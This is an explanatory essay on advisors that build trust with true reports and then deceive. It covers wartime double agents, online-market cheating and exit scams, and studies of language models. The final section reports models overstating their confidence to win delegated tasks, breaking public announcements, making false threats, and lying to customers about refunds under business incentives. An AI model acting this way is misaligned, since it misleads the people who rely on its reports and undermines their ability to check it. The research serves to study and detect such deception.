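To test whether the cautious players were simply nervous about a large decision, the experimenters asked decision makers in four sessions to state, on every question, the probability that their advisor was a machine. Trusting players raised their estimates about as much after a true answer to the fifth question as after a true answer to the fourth, while cautious players raised theirs far more after the fifth. The cautious players had evidently understood that a human advisor would probably lie on the fifth question, so a true answer was unusually good evidence of a machine.

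The finance minister would make the coarse mistake with her fifty easy questions if she assumed that a strategic system would falsify half its answers. She would then expect it to be right 50% of the time and an honest, able system to be right 95% of the time, so each right answer would multiply her odds of honest to strategic by 1.9. Ten right answers would raise those odds from 5:1 to about 3,000:1. But if a strategic system answers easy questions truthfully, the correct odds are still 5:1.

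### Variations on the game

Ettinger and Jehiel changed one feature of the game at a time. The table shows how often human advisors used the deceptive tactic in each version and what they earned over the first five questions.

| Version | Deceptive tactic, equilibrium | Deceptive tactic, observed | Deceivers' earnings | Other human advisors' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% | 361 | 292 |
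| Fifth question counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% | 675 | 403 |
| 10% honest machines | 7.5% | 25% | 355 | 297 |
| Game ends after the fifth question | 14% | 5% | 353 | 316 |
| Decision makers know the advisors' payoffs | 14% | 19% | 317 | 290 |

Making the fifth question more important should have made deception more common, but it became somewhat less common. The observed rate of 19% is close to the equilibrium figure, but in equilibrium deceivers would earn no more than anyone else, and here they earned two thirds more. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that giving the fifth question a weight of ten made it more conspicuous. The share of cautious decision makers was slightly higher, at 30%, and some advisors may have expected this and given up on the tactic.

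Halving the number of honest machines barely changed how often the students acting as advisors deceived. In equilibrium, the rate of deception should have fallen by almost half, because a clean record is worth less when few advisors are honest.

The version that ended after the fifth question is the hardest to explain. In equilibrium the last fifteen questions have no effect on the first five, yet removing them cut the use of the deceptive tactic from 28% to 5%. Advisors who lied at random would have matched the tactic about 3% of the time. The short version also let advisors lie as often as they liked, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because 28% of human advisors still used the tactic when the experimenters removed the limit on lies from the twenty-question game. Ettinger and Jehiel say their model doesn't explain the short game well. One possibility they raise is that the fifth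 question stood out more when it was also the last.

In the last version, the decision makers knew that human advisors gained from their losses. This made little difference at first. In round 1, deceivers earned 375 points and other human advisors earned 298. In round 2, the figures were 386 and 257. In rounds 3 to 5, the two groups earned about the same, with no significant difference. The deceivers' higher average over all five rounds, 317 against 290, came from the first two.

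### A decision that comes only once

The minister will probably decide only once whether to give up the currency, so the early rounds are a better guide to her situation than the later ones. In those rounds, telling people that an advisor might want them to fail did not protect them, because they also needed experience with the game.

Being deceived was the most useful experience. In rounds 4 and 5 of the standard sessions, 30% of the decision makers who had already met a deceiver were cautious on the fifth question, compared with 3% of those who had not. When decision makers knew the advisors' payoffs, the figures for the same rounds were 60% and 17%. The pairings were random, so the experience itself probably caused the difference. Among decision makers who had not met a deceiver, knowing the advisors' payoffs had only a modest effect.

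The minister can't learn from repeated experience as the students did. They discovered the lie as soon as they had chosen, and they met a new advisor a few minutes later. The minister won't know the results of a currency union for ten years, and even then a bad result might look like bad luck. Other people's experience might help her, but Ettinger and Jehiel did not test whether reading about the tactic teaches people as well as falling for it does. They argue that this kind of deception will remain important in practice because novices keep replacing experienced people.

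It is unclear which version of the game is closer to her situation. The ministry would keep asking the system for monthly figures after the currency decision, as in the twenty-question game, where deception was common. If she planned to stop using the system after the decision, the short game would be closer. But the players who rarely deceived in the short game were students, and a capable AI system with its own aims might not share their reluctance.

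Participants in the experiment also had much less reason to trust their advisor at the start than the minister has. Four out of five advisors were enemies, and a decision maker who reasoned correctly would have thought the fifth announcement about as likely to be true as false. The minister initially thinks an honest system is five times as likely as a strategic one. Even if she reasons perfectly rather than coarsely, she will mostly believe the system's advice on the currency, so a strategic system could mislead her.

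### Carrying trust from one task to another

The students answered the same kind of question twenty times, while the minister has to extend her trust from monthly figures to a different subject. Several studies of people using AI have measured how far trust carries over from one subject to another. In most of them, the AI had no hidden aim, and the researchers either scripted its mistakes or showed participants a model's answers. These studies can therefore show when people overestimate an AI's ability, but not how well they would detect an attempt to mislead them.

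In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 American adults use what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. On each trial, they chose whether to let the AI answer, saw its answer and the correct one, and then estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

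People carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 percentage points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. But in this experiment the carryover misled people, because the AI's accuracy on one task was no guide to its accuracy on the next.

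Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. This makes inherited trust more dangerous, because a user who arrives with too much confidence will be slow to lose it. The minister would get no feedback to correct that confidence until long after the decision.

People generalise more from some observations than from others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test problems on subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their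 estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them from the text of the two questions.

These expectations can lead people to use a model where it fails. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will reasonably assume it can also solve single-variable ones. They might do better with a weaker model that can only do arithmetic, because they would use it only for that.

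In their data, larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot. After seeing a few answers from the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, people became too confident about what else those models could do. More capable models could therefore perform worse on the questions people chose to give them. Those models are long out of date, and current ones fail on different questions. But the same problem would still arise wherever an AI's abilities don't follow the pattern people expect, such as when a system is excellent at monthly statistics but poor at judging currency unions.

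### How people count mistakes

A track record can look impressive because the questions were easy, so it matters whether people take difficulty into account. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and its mistakes were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success.

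More mistakes led to lower bids, with an average of 27 cents after one mistake, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The average bid was 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected easy mistakes to do more damage, since a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Easy mistakes clearly did more harm only among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, and only when they saw five mistakes. Most participants seem to have counted the errors without giving much weight to whether the diagrams were easy or hard. If people count successes in the same way, an advisor could gain as much trust from fifty correct easy predictions as from fifty correct hard ones. The experiment did not test this, and it used only one kind of task.

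The bids also responded weakly to the tool's record. Someone indifferent to risk should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The tool's success rates in the demonstrations were 90% and 50%, respectively. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had some reason to expect lower rates than they had seen. But a 40-point fall in observed accuracy reduced the implied chance of success by only 12 points, which fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

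### When trust is highest

Trust in the AI's general ability also affects how carefully people examine a particular answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people thirty problems in sequence, with help from a simulated AI. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses for invented patients. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their minds. They learned the correct answer each time and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors' AI was right about 71% of the time.

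When doctors disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Doctors with low trust made the opposite error more often, rejecting 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% for other doctors. These are correlations, and some doctors may be both more trusting and more willing to change their answers. But the results suggest that people check an advisor least when its reputation is best, which is when a strategic advisor would want to mislead them.

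Small changes to how the AI presented its answers reduced the problem. When a participant's trust was above 8, the researchers had the AI add a reason why its answer might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%, depending on the group, and made final decisions more accurate. A forced ten-second pause also helped members of the public. Adding a reason every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading the reasons carefully.

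A ministry could do the same and require a counterargument whenever its officials trust a system most. The AI in the experiment had no reason to make its counterarguments weak, but an advisor acting strategically could criticise its own recommendation with objections that are easy to dismiss. The ministry would therefore do better to get the counterarguments from someone else.

### Suspecting people more than machines

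Only one of these experiments, run at Waseda University in Tokyo, involved hidden aims. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), 262 people played a guessing game with either a human or a computer advisor. A hidden pot contained either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse. In each period the advisor saw three draws from the pot and recommended a colour, and the other player guessed which colour had more balls. The pot stayed the same for ten or twenty periods, and the guessers didn't learn whether they were right until the end.

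In most versions, guessers knew there was a 20% or 50% chance that their advisor was biased, but not whether it was. A biased human advisor earned money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour, and a biased computer program nearly always recommended one particular colour. Guessers also knew the rules the programs followed, including a 10% rate of random error. The programs were much simpler than language models.

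A guesser with no other information should always follow the recommendation, because even a possibly biased advisor gives some evidence. Guessers followed possibly biased humans only about 75% of the time. They became less likely to comply when a human changed the recommendation, which Kamijo and colleagues interpret as doubt about the advisor's knowledge. They also became less likely to comply when a human kept repeating the recommendation, which Kamijo and colleagues interpret as suspicion of bias. Repetition did not have this effect when guessers knew that a human advisor was unbiased.

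Guessers were more willing to follow programs than human advisors, by about 6 percentage points on average. The gap was larger when the advisor was biased. Guessers followed biased humans about 67% of the time and biased programs about 82%. They were also less suspicious of repeated recommendations from a program than from a person, although the stated chance of bias was the same.

This result suggests that people look for ulterior motives less readily in a machine than in a person, even after being told that the machine may have been built to favour one answer. The result is tentative, because it comes from only 44 pairs with a biased advisor, and the games with programs lasted twice as long as most of those with humans. Following the programs was also not a mistake, since a guesser with no other information could do no better in this game.

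In one version, the guessers could also draw one ball of their own in each period. One ball is weaker evidence than the advisor's three, but these guessers rejected wrong recommendations more often than those who had only the advisor's recommendation, and their guesses were no less accurate overall. The minister could similarly get a separate estimate of the effects of a currency union from people who have not seen the system's answer. Even a rough estimate would give her some basis for doubting the system on the one question its record does not cover.

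## Cases from espionage, online markets and finance

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter named Vincent, who would tell the first person to order at a large table that her choice of starter was not good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. The party then trusted him when he recommended the most expensive wine, which raised both the bill and his tip.

Vincent gave up only the difference in price between two starters. An intelligence service that wants the enemy to believe a false report may first have to give away real military secrets. Two operations from the Second World War show how much this sacrifice can vary.

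### The captured Soviet radios

The Red Orchestra was the German name for the Soviet spy networks in wartime Western Europe, which reported to Moscow mainly by radio. From August 1942, after arresting several of the operators, the Germans used the networks' radios and codes to send Moscow their own reports. Ettinger and Jehiel give this as an example of the deceptive tactic. They suppose that the Germans sent accurate reports at first so that Moscow would believe a false one at a key moment, such as a major offensive.

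In December 1942 the Germans arrested Leopold Trepper, who ran the Soviet spy network in France. He offered to cooperate, and within three weeks they were transmitting to Moscow in his name, hoping to catch his remaining colleagues and mislead Moscow about German plans. The CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979), a history of the Soviet networks, suggests that the operation mostly failed.

Moscow was hard to mislead because it usually gave the same task to several networks and compared the answers. Its agents in Switzerland were also getting high-level information from the German commands almost as soon as the commands had it. The Germans therefore avoided specific falsehoods about troop movements and sent general statements, although Trepper's reports had never been so vague. Moscow kept asking for precise details. In June 1943 the German command in the West, which had to approve the material,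 objected to releasing any more, arguing that only precise answers would stop Moscow from seeing through the operation and that confusing Moscow did not justify giving them. The command released more material twelve days later, but Trepper escaped in September and the transmissions in his name ended.

The Germans were also careless. They sent some reports several times, and once sent identical reports on the same day from two agents supposedly in Paris and Marseilles. To reassure Moscow that Trepper was free, they let him appear at his usual meeting places while they watched from a distance. He later said he had smuggled out a full account of his arrest. Some people believe he had agreed with Moscow in advance to deceive his captors. According to the CIA's history, there is a strong case against this theory, partly because the Soviets imprisoned him after the war.

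On either view, the history concludes that "Moscow profited much more than did Berlin". For example, the Germans sent Moscow an up-to-date report, which it badly wanted, on what they knew about British forces in the Mediterranean. Horst Kopkow, a Gestapo officer, said in a statement in the CIA's files that three of the radio "games" had also failed to uncover further Soviet networks. The Germans gave away real intelligence to gain Moscow's trust, and probably never gained enough trust to exploit. The Red Orchestra case is therefore good evidence that people attempt the deceptive tactic, but offers little evidence that it works.

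A smaller deception by the same German unit was more successful. In January 1944 Victor Sukolov, a captured Soviet officer working under German control, met Paul Legendre, who had led a French resistance network in the Marseilles region. When Legendre mentioned that his wife had been deported, Sukolov promised to get her released, and did. According to the CIA's history, Legendre concluded that Soviet intelligence must be very powerful and gave Sukolov a complete list of his agents in Marseilles, which allowed the Gestapo to penetrate the network.

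The Gestapo gave up little by freeing one prisoner in exchange for that list. Legendre correctly inferred that Sukolov had powerful friends, but misidentified them. The Gestapo could release a prisoner far more easily than Moscow could, so the kept promise should have made Legendre more suspicious.

### Garbo and the Normandy landings

The British gave up much less to build trust. Juan Pujol was a Spaniard who hated Nazism and persuaded German intelligence to employ him as a spy in Britain. At first he made up his reports in Lisbon with the help of a guidebook. In 1942 he came to London to work for MI5, the British security service, which gave him the codename Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote the Germans 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words.

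Some of the reports were true but useless. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 made sure the letter was postmarked well before the landings but arrived too late to be a warning. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent".

MI5 tried something similar with the Normandy landings on 6 June 1944. Garbo told the Germans to expect an urgent message at three that morning, which would warn that troops near Southampton were about to leave for France. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book on MI5's archive, says that the British timed the warning to make no military difference. The German radio operator missed the appointment. Garbo complained bitterly, and his reputation rose further because the Germans could blame only themselves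 for the delay.

Unlike the enemy in the two-question game, MI5 gave up almost nothing by telling the truth first, because the true reports reached the Germans too late to act on. The letter about the convoy was evidence that Garbo had a source on the Clyde, but it gave the Germans no reason to think he would tell them anything they could use.

Much of his record could not be checked. Morrison (2023), in *The Art of Double-Cross*, describes a long series of reports about a huge, imaginary arms depot in the Chislehurst caves in Kent. The Germans praised the reports. They seem to have counted reports as successes when nothing had contradicted them, even if no event had confirmed them. The British could also read German messages, so they knew which stories the Germans believed and could adjust the next ones.

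Garbo sent his most important lie on 9 June, three days after the landings. He reported that Normandy was a diversion and that an army group under General Patton was still waiting in south-east England to attack the Pas de Calais. This army group did not exist. According to Thames & Hudson, the German high command had just authorised strong reinforcements for Normandy, but halted them after the message reached Hitler. MI5 says the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August.

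It is hard to know how much of this was due to Garbo. Hitler already thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely target, and Garbo's message was only one part of a large deception. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) lists plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and a bombing campaign that dropped two bombs on Calais for each one on Normandy. According to an article on HistoryNet, historians cannot easily divide the credit for German decisions between the double agents and other causes.

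Garbo kept his reputation even after the decisive lie. In late July, the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. In Sobel's game, the decision maker learns at once that a message was false, but a warning that an attack is still to come does not become false on any obvious date. The Germans could also suppose that the Allies had changed their minds. Morrison notes that the Germans had supposed this a year earlier, after the British planted false plans for an attack on Greece and the Allies invaded Sicily instead.

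The Germans had once been more demanding. In 1941 they told Pujol to send "concrete information with dates" and complained that his reports were of little use. By May 1944 they were telling him that their questions were only a guide, since he was the better judge of what his agents could find out. They had also stopped trying to send other spies, because they thought he was supplying so much. Moscow's trust was harder to win because it kept asking Trepper's captors precise questions and could check the answers against other sources, whereas the Germans let Pujol choose what to report and had little to check it against.

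### Sellers who cheat on expensive goods

Online sellers can exploit a rating system in much the same way. If every sale counts equally, a seller can earn good ratings on cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. Kerr and Cohen (2009) call this weakness "value imbalance" in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*.

Suppose a seller makes a profit of 25% of the price on an honest sale and keeps the whole price when it sends nothing. It makes 99 honest sales at $10 and then cheats on one sale at $1,000. Its profit is $1,247.50 ($247.50 + $1,000), compared with $497.50 if it had been honest throughout. It has still delivered 99% of its orders, but a rating weighted by price would be 990/1,990, or about 50%.

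Kerr and Cohen tested this strategy in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the cheating strategy being tested. Buyers found out 14 days after paying whether the seller had cheated them, and always reported it truthfully. The table shows what cheating sellers earned under five published systems for judging sellers, as a percentage of what honest sellers earned.

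| System | How it judges sellers | Cheating at random | Cheating on expensive goods | Several strategies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | Buyer's own experience | 122% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta | Count of all buyers' reports | 63% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | Own experience first, then reports | 58% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | Own experience first, then referrals | 82% | 200% | 723% |
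| Basic Trunits | Trust units, in proportion to price | 0% | 35% | 578% |

Three of the systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but failed when cheats chose which sales to be honest about. Researchers who test a system only against random cheats will therefore overestimate how well it works. TRAVOS did worst against value-based cheating, apparently because its buyers ignored other people's warnings about a seller once they had enough good experience with that seller themselves.

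Basic Trunits was the exception. A seller needs enough trust units to make a sale, and more expensive sales require more units. The market operator holds the units until the buyer reports back, and the seller loses them if it cheated. Many small honest sales therefore don't let a seller make one very large sale. But new sellers received some units free, so cheats could open an account, use up the units and open another. When cheats combined this with other strategies, they earned almost six times as much as honest sellers.

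These results show only that the weaknesses exist. Kerr and Cohen chose the cheats' settings arbitrarily, and the number of cheats was unrealistically high. Better-tuned cheats might have earned more, but buyers in a real market might notice things that simulated buyers could not.

A seller can also alternate between honest and dishonest periods. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that such a seller could exploit four trust models indefinitely, but not a fifth, in which each round of cheating increases the number of honest sales needed to regain the same level of trust.

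### Market operators who take the money

Darknet markets are anonymous websites that sell mostly illegal goods, so a cheated buyer can't go to court. Many use escrow, in which the market holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes this system on the market Agora. Escrow protects the buyer on large and small orders, whatever the seller's rating. But some sellers on Agora required buyers to release the payment before the goods arrived, which removed the protection.

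Escrow also requires everyone to trust the operators, who hold other people's money much as a bank does. Evolution was the largest such market and was known for stability and professionalism. Its operators shut it down on 18 March 2015, apparently to steal the bitcoins in its escrow accounts, according to *Anonymous online purchases with exhaustive operational security* (2015). This kind of theft is called an exit scam. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) reports that traders took two or three days to start realising what was happening. Sellers who moved to other markets had to open new accounts and lost their ratings, although they had done nothing wrong.

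A simple calculation shows why operators might steal the money held in escrow. Suppose payments stay in escrow for two weeks and the operators charge a 4% commission. The account then holds two weeks of sales, equal to 50 weeks of commission. If the operators stay open for another week, they earn one more week's commission but risk losing the account to the police. If sales are steady, stealing the money pays better once the weekly risk of a raid exceeds 2%. If sales are growing quickly, they have a reason to wait until there is more to steal, so an operator who reasons this way will look most reliable just before leaving.

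Some markets now also require sellers to risk their own money. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a forum that sells tools for hiding malicious software. Its moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules and reopen them only after the seller pays a deposit of $500 to $1,500. Sellers are also expected to use a guarantor, who holds the buyer's payment and settles disputes. A fixed deposit deters cheating much more strongly on a $100 sale than on a $10,000 sale.

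There is only limited evidence that these measures work. *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* examined the offers on Hansa, then the second-largest market, in March 2017. For three types of drugs, it estimated a probability of over 83% that a randomly chosen seller would deliver. That is high for a market without legal protection, but it doesn't show how much ratings or escrow contributed. Because the rate is an average, it also doesn't show whether sellers cheated more on large orders.

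Ratings may not have helped buyers much. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8% of 184,804 ratings on Silk Road, an earlier market, were positive. When nearly every seller has excellent ratings, buyers can't easily use them to identify one who is planning to cheat.

### How common the strategy is

These cases show that people can build trust with good information or honest service and then profit from betraying it. They don't show how often people try this or how often it works, because failed and undetected attempts are probably missing from the record. For example, a seller who loses buyers' trust after three small sales never gets the chance to steal much, so the attempt is unlikely to be recorded.

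Successful deceptions can go unrecorded because the victims never discover them. Garbo's story became public because he published an autobiography in 1985 and MI5 later released its files. The Germans had given him a medal, so anyone relying on their assessment would have counted him as an honest and unusually able source.

It can also be unclear whether a known betrayal was planned. Evolution's operators would have built the same good record whether they intended to steal the money from the beginning or meant to run a reliable market and changed their minds when the sum became too tempting or the police came too close.

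Exit scams are relatively easy to count because the money disappears and users notice within days. Misleading advice is much harder to count, especially when its results take years to appear and have many possible causes. If an advisor misled the finance minister about the currency union, the case might never appear on any list of deceptions.

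## How language models behave when their reports affect trust

Outsiders can rarely tell whether bad advice was a lie, because they don't know what the advisor believed. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by telling it the truth and comparing that with what it reports. Raghu Arghal, Saswati Sarkar and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti do this in *The Confidence Game*, in which a model earns a fee only when someone trusts it with a task.

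### Claiming too much confidence

The advisor in this game also offers to do the work. Some tasks are easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, and others are hard, with a 15% chance. The advisor knows which kind it faces and reports either high or low confidence. The decision maker can then delegate the task for a fee of 0.10 or do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort. A finished task is worth 1 to her, so she should delegate only if the advisor's chance of success is above 60%.

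The advisor keeps its fee even if it fails at the task, and a strategic advisor reports whatever will earn it the most over two rounds. The decision maker doesn't know whether the advisor is strategic or how able it is. An able advisor finds 80% of tasks easy, compared with 20% for a less able one. The decision maker sees how well the advisor does only if she delegates the task, so the advisor can avoid a visible failure by getting her not to delegate.

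This strategic advisor aims to keep the decision maker using it, like the candidate in Salonen and Wiberg's game, and a commercial AI system might well have the same aim. The advisor gains nothing from the decision maker's losses, unlike the enemy in Sobel's model.

Advisors can't all report honestly in equilibrium, for the same reason as in the noisy version of the two-question game. If the decision maker expected every advisor to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic advisor could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without hurting its reputation.

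How much the advisor lies depends on whether the decision maker would keep delegating to it after a failure. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the advisor is honest and a 50% chance that it is able, and she expects strategic advisors to claim high confidence every time. If the advisor reports high confidence and then fails, its reputation drops to 13% and she stops delegating. If she had started at 90% for both, its reputation would drop only to 75% and she would keep delegating. The better-trusted advisor therefore has no reason to admit that a task is hard.

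The less trusted advisor must weigh this round's fee against the next round's. A false claim guarantees the first fee but creates an 85% chance of losing the second. Lying about every hard task is worthwhile only if the advisor values the first fee at least 0.85 times as much as the second. Below that level, it still lies about some hard tasks, at an equilibrium rate of about 65% in this example. It can't just tell the truth and wait, partly because admitting that a task is hard makes it look less able.

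### How one model played

The researchers gave the advisor's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it that it was strategic and able, explained the payoffs and asked it to earn as much as possible. They also told it what the decision maker believed about it and whether the task was easy or hard. They varied the decision maker's beliefs and the weights of the two rounds, and collected about 4,000 reports, all from the first round.

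The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, although it had information that it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting easy tasks correctly 98% of the time. The table shows how often it claimed high confidence on hard tasks when the decision maker trusted it enough to delegate. The equilibrium figures of 57% are averages over several starting beliefs.

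| Share of total weight on the first fee | Equilibrium, if one failure would lose her trust | Model | Equilibrium, if her trust would survive | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 57% | 100% | 55% |
| 25% | 57% | 59% | 100% | 64% |
| 45% | 57% | 53% | 100% | 58% |
| 65% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 75% |

The model lied more when the first fee counted for most, which is a sound strategy for an advisor whose reputation is fragile. But it followed the same pattern when a failure would have cost it nothing. The researchers also asked the model what it expected to earn from each report, and its estimates help explain this. It put the chance that a confident report would win the task at 68% in cases where the decision maker was certain to delegate. It also expected to receive less than half of the second fee in cases where that fee was guaranteed whatever it reported.

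When these estimates led the model to expect one report to earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. It therefore seems to have held back from lying because it underestimated how much the decision maker trusted it, and a model that understood her better might have lied more.

The 56% figure doesn't show how often models lie of their own accord, because the instructions called the model strategic and gave it no reason to value honesty. The rate also depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 62% to 86% under four other versions of the instructions.

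In the first row of the table, the second fee counts nineteen times as much as the first. At that ratio, an enemy with a starting reputation of 60% in Sobel's two-question game would always answer the first question truthfully. This model still lied about more than half of the hard tasks. Such lies would eventually show up in a track record. An honest advisor's confident reports would come true 85% of the time, while those of an able advisor that reported as this model did would come true about 76% of the time. A decision maker could probably notice the difference after about a hundred delegated tasks.

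In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. The researchers asked it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, both plainly and as part of the game. When asked plainly, it was 82% confident on average and got 73% right. In the game, its average confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to about 67%, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. It claimed complete certainty in more than half of its reports in the game. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game, but only 74% of the time in it.

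The researchers also calculated that a decision maker who took every report in the first test at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest advisor. Even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated, she could recover less than a third of that loss. She can't recover the rest because the model describes many hard tasks exactly as it describes easy ones, and discounting all its reports doesn't reveal which are which. Similarly, if the finance minister learned that her system sometimes exaggerated, she could trust all its recommendations a little less, but she still wouldn't know which one to reject.

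Greater ability would reduce the damage but not remove it. If every advisor were strategic, a decision maker who believed their reports would do better with no advisor unless at least 64% of the advisors were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of the possible gains.

### Broken promises in repeated games

*The Confidence Game* measured only one round of reports. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play together for ten rounds, so each could learn whether the others kept their word. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in groups of five. In each round, a player wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards, the players saw what the others had done and rated how much they trusted them.

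The researchers used six standard games. In one, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. In another, everyone loses unless at least one player volunteers to accept a personal loss. Players were not bound by their announcements.

When all five players were copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the restaurant game but only 15% in a game that rewarded joint effort. Across games, the rate ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games where models broke announcements most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted the private plan the player had already written. Shi and colleagues call these lies premeditated, although they caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

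Some of these lies harmed nobody. In the restaurant game, the Llama players nearly always announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. All five ended up better off than the GPT-5.2 players, who ordered the expensive meal every time. So a model that often breaks its announcements is not always exploiting the other players.

When the rate of lying changed over time, it usually fell, which is the opposite of building trust first and deceiving later. In the restaurant game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, both GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements at first but kept most of them by the end.

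Lying increased only for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% from the fifth round on. But only 4.5% of those broken announcements went against its private plan, so it doesn't seem to have been waiting for the right moment to lie. The other models' early lies don't show that they couldn't wait, because every round mattered equally. Most enemies in Sobel's game also lie at once when the two decisions matter equally.

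When the researchers mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten rounds, although every player could see which players had broken their word.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied a longer and more violent game. Twenty copies of gpt-5-mini built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns and could raid their neighbours. In most versions, each player declared whom it would attack next turn, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the players then did.

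When nobody had told the players that they could lie, 44% of their declarations were false. With explicit permission, this rose to 65%. In most of the false declarations, a player made a threat it didn't carry out or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Players promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. When players could see how truthful their neighbours had been, these betrayals became rarer, but the overall rate of false declarations hardly changed.

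A player might have declared its actual plan and then changed the plan when the situation changed, so not every false declaration was a lie. The betrayal rate is a share of all declarations, including threats, so players must have broken their promises of peace at a higher rate.

A low rate of betrayal is only mildly reassuring, because an advisor that builds trust in order to exploit it will also lie very rarely. To detect this tactic, researchers would need to know whether the few betrayals came when the advisor had the most to gain.

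### Honesty that depends on the setting

The models in these games had explicit goals and rivals. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary setting, customer service, in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. They first used a neutral question to test each model's knowledge of what a customer was owed, such as a refund to the original card. They then gave the model a private business reason to avoid paying, without suggesting that it lie, and had it deal with a simulated customer.

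Of the 18 models tested, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied under these conditions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of the cases. The average rate of lying was about 25%. It rose to about 69% when the researchers explicitly told the models to deny what the customer was owed, so many models that seldom lied for the company's benefit were capable of doing so.

The researchers also varied how much the customer trusted the model at the start. This had almost no effect on how often models lied, but a large effect on how often the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers programmed trusting customers to check fewer claims. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment also accepted more of an AI's wrong answers when they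 trusted it.

These models did not save their lies for customers who trusted them, which a strategic advisor would do. But the researchers never told the models how much the customer trusted them, so the models would have had to work it out from the conversation.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) found much more deception in a game built on Minecraft. Four players each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth most to a player alone in the room. The fourth is a "death room", where players lose points. One player has secret information that identifies the death room. It can warn the others and still try to get a food room to itself.

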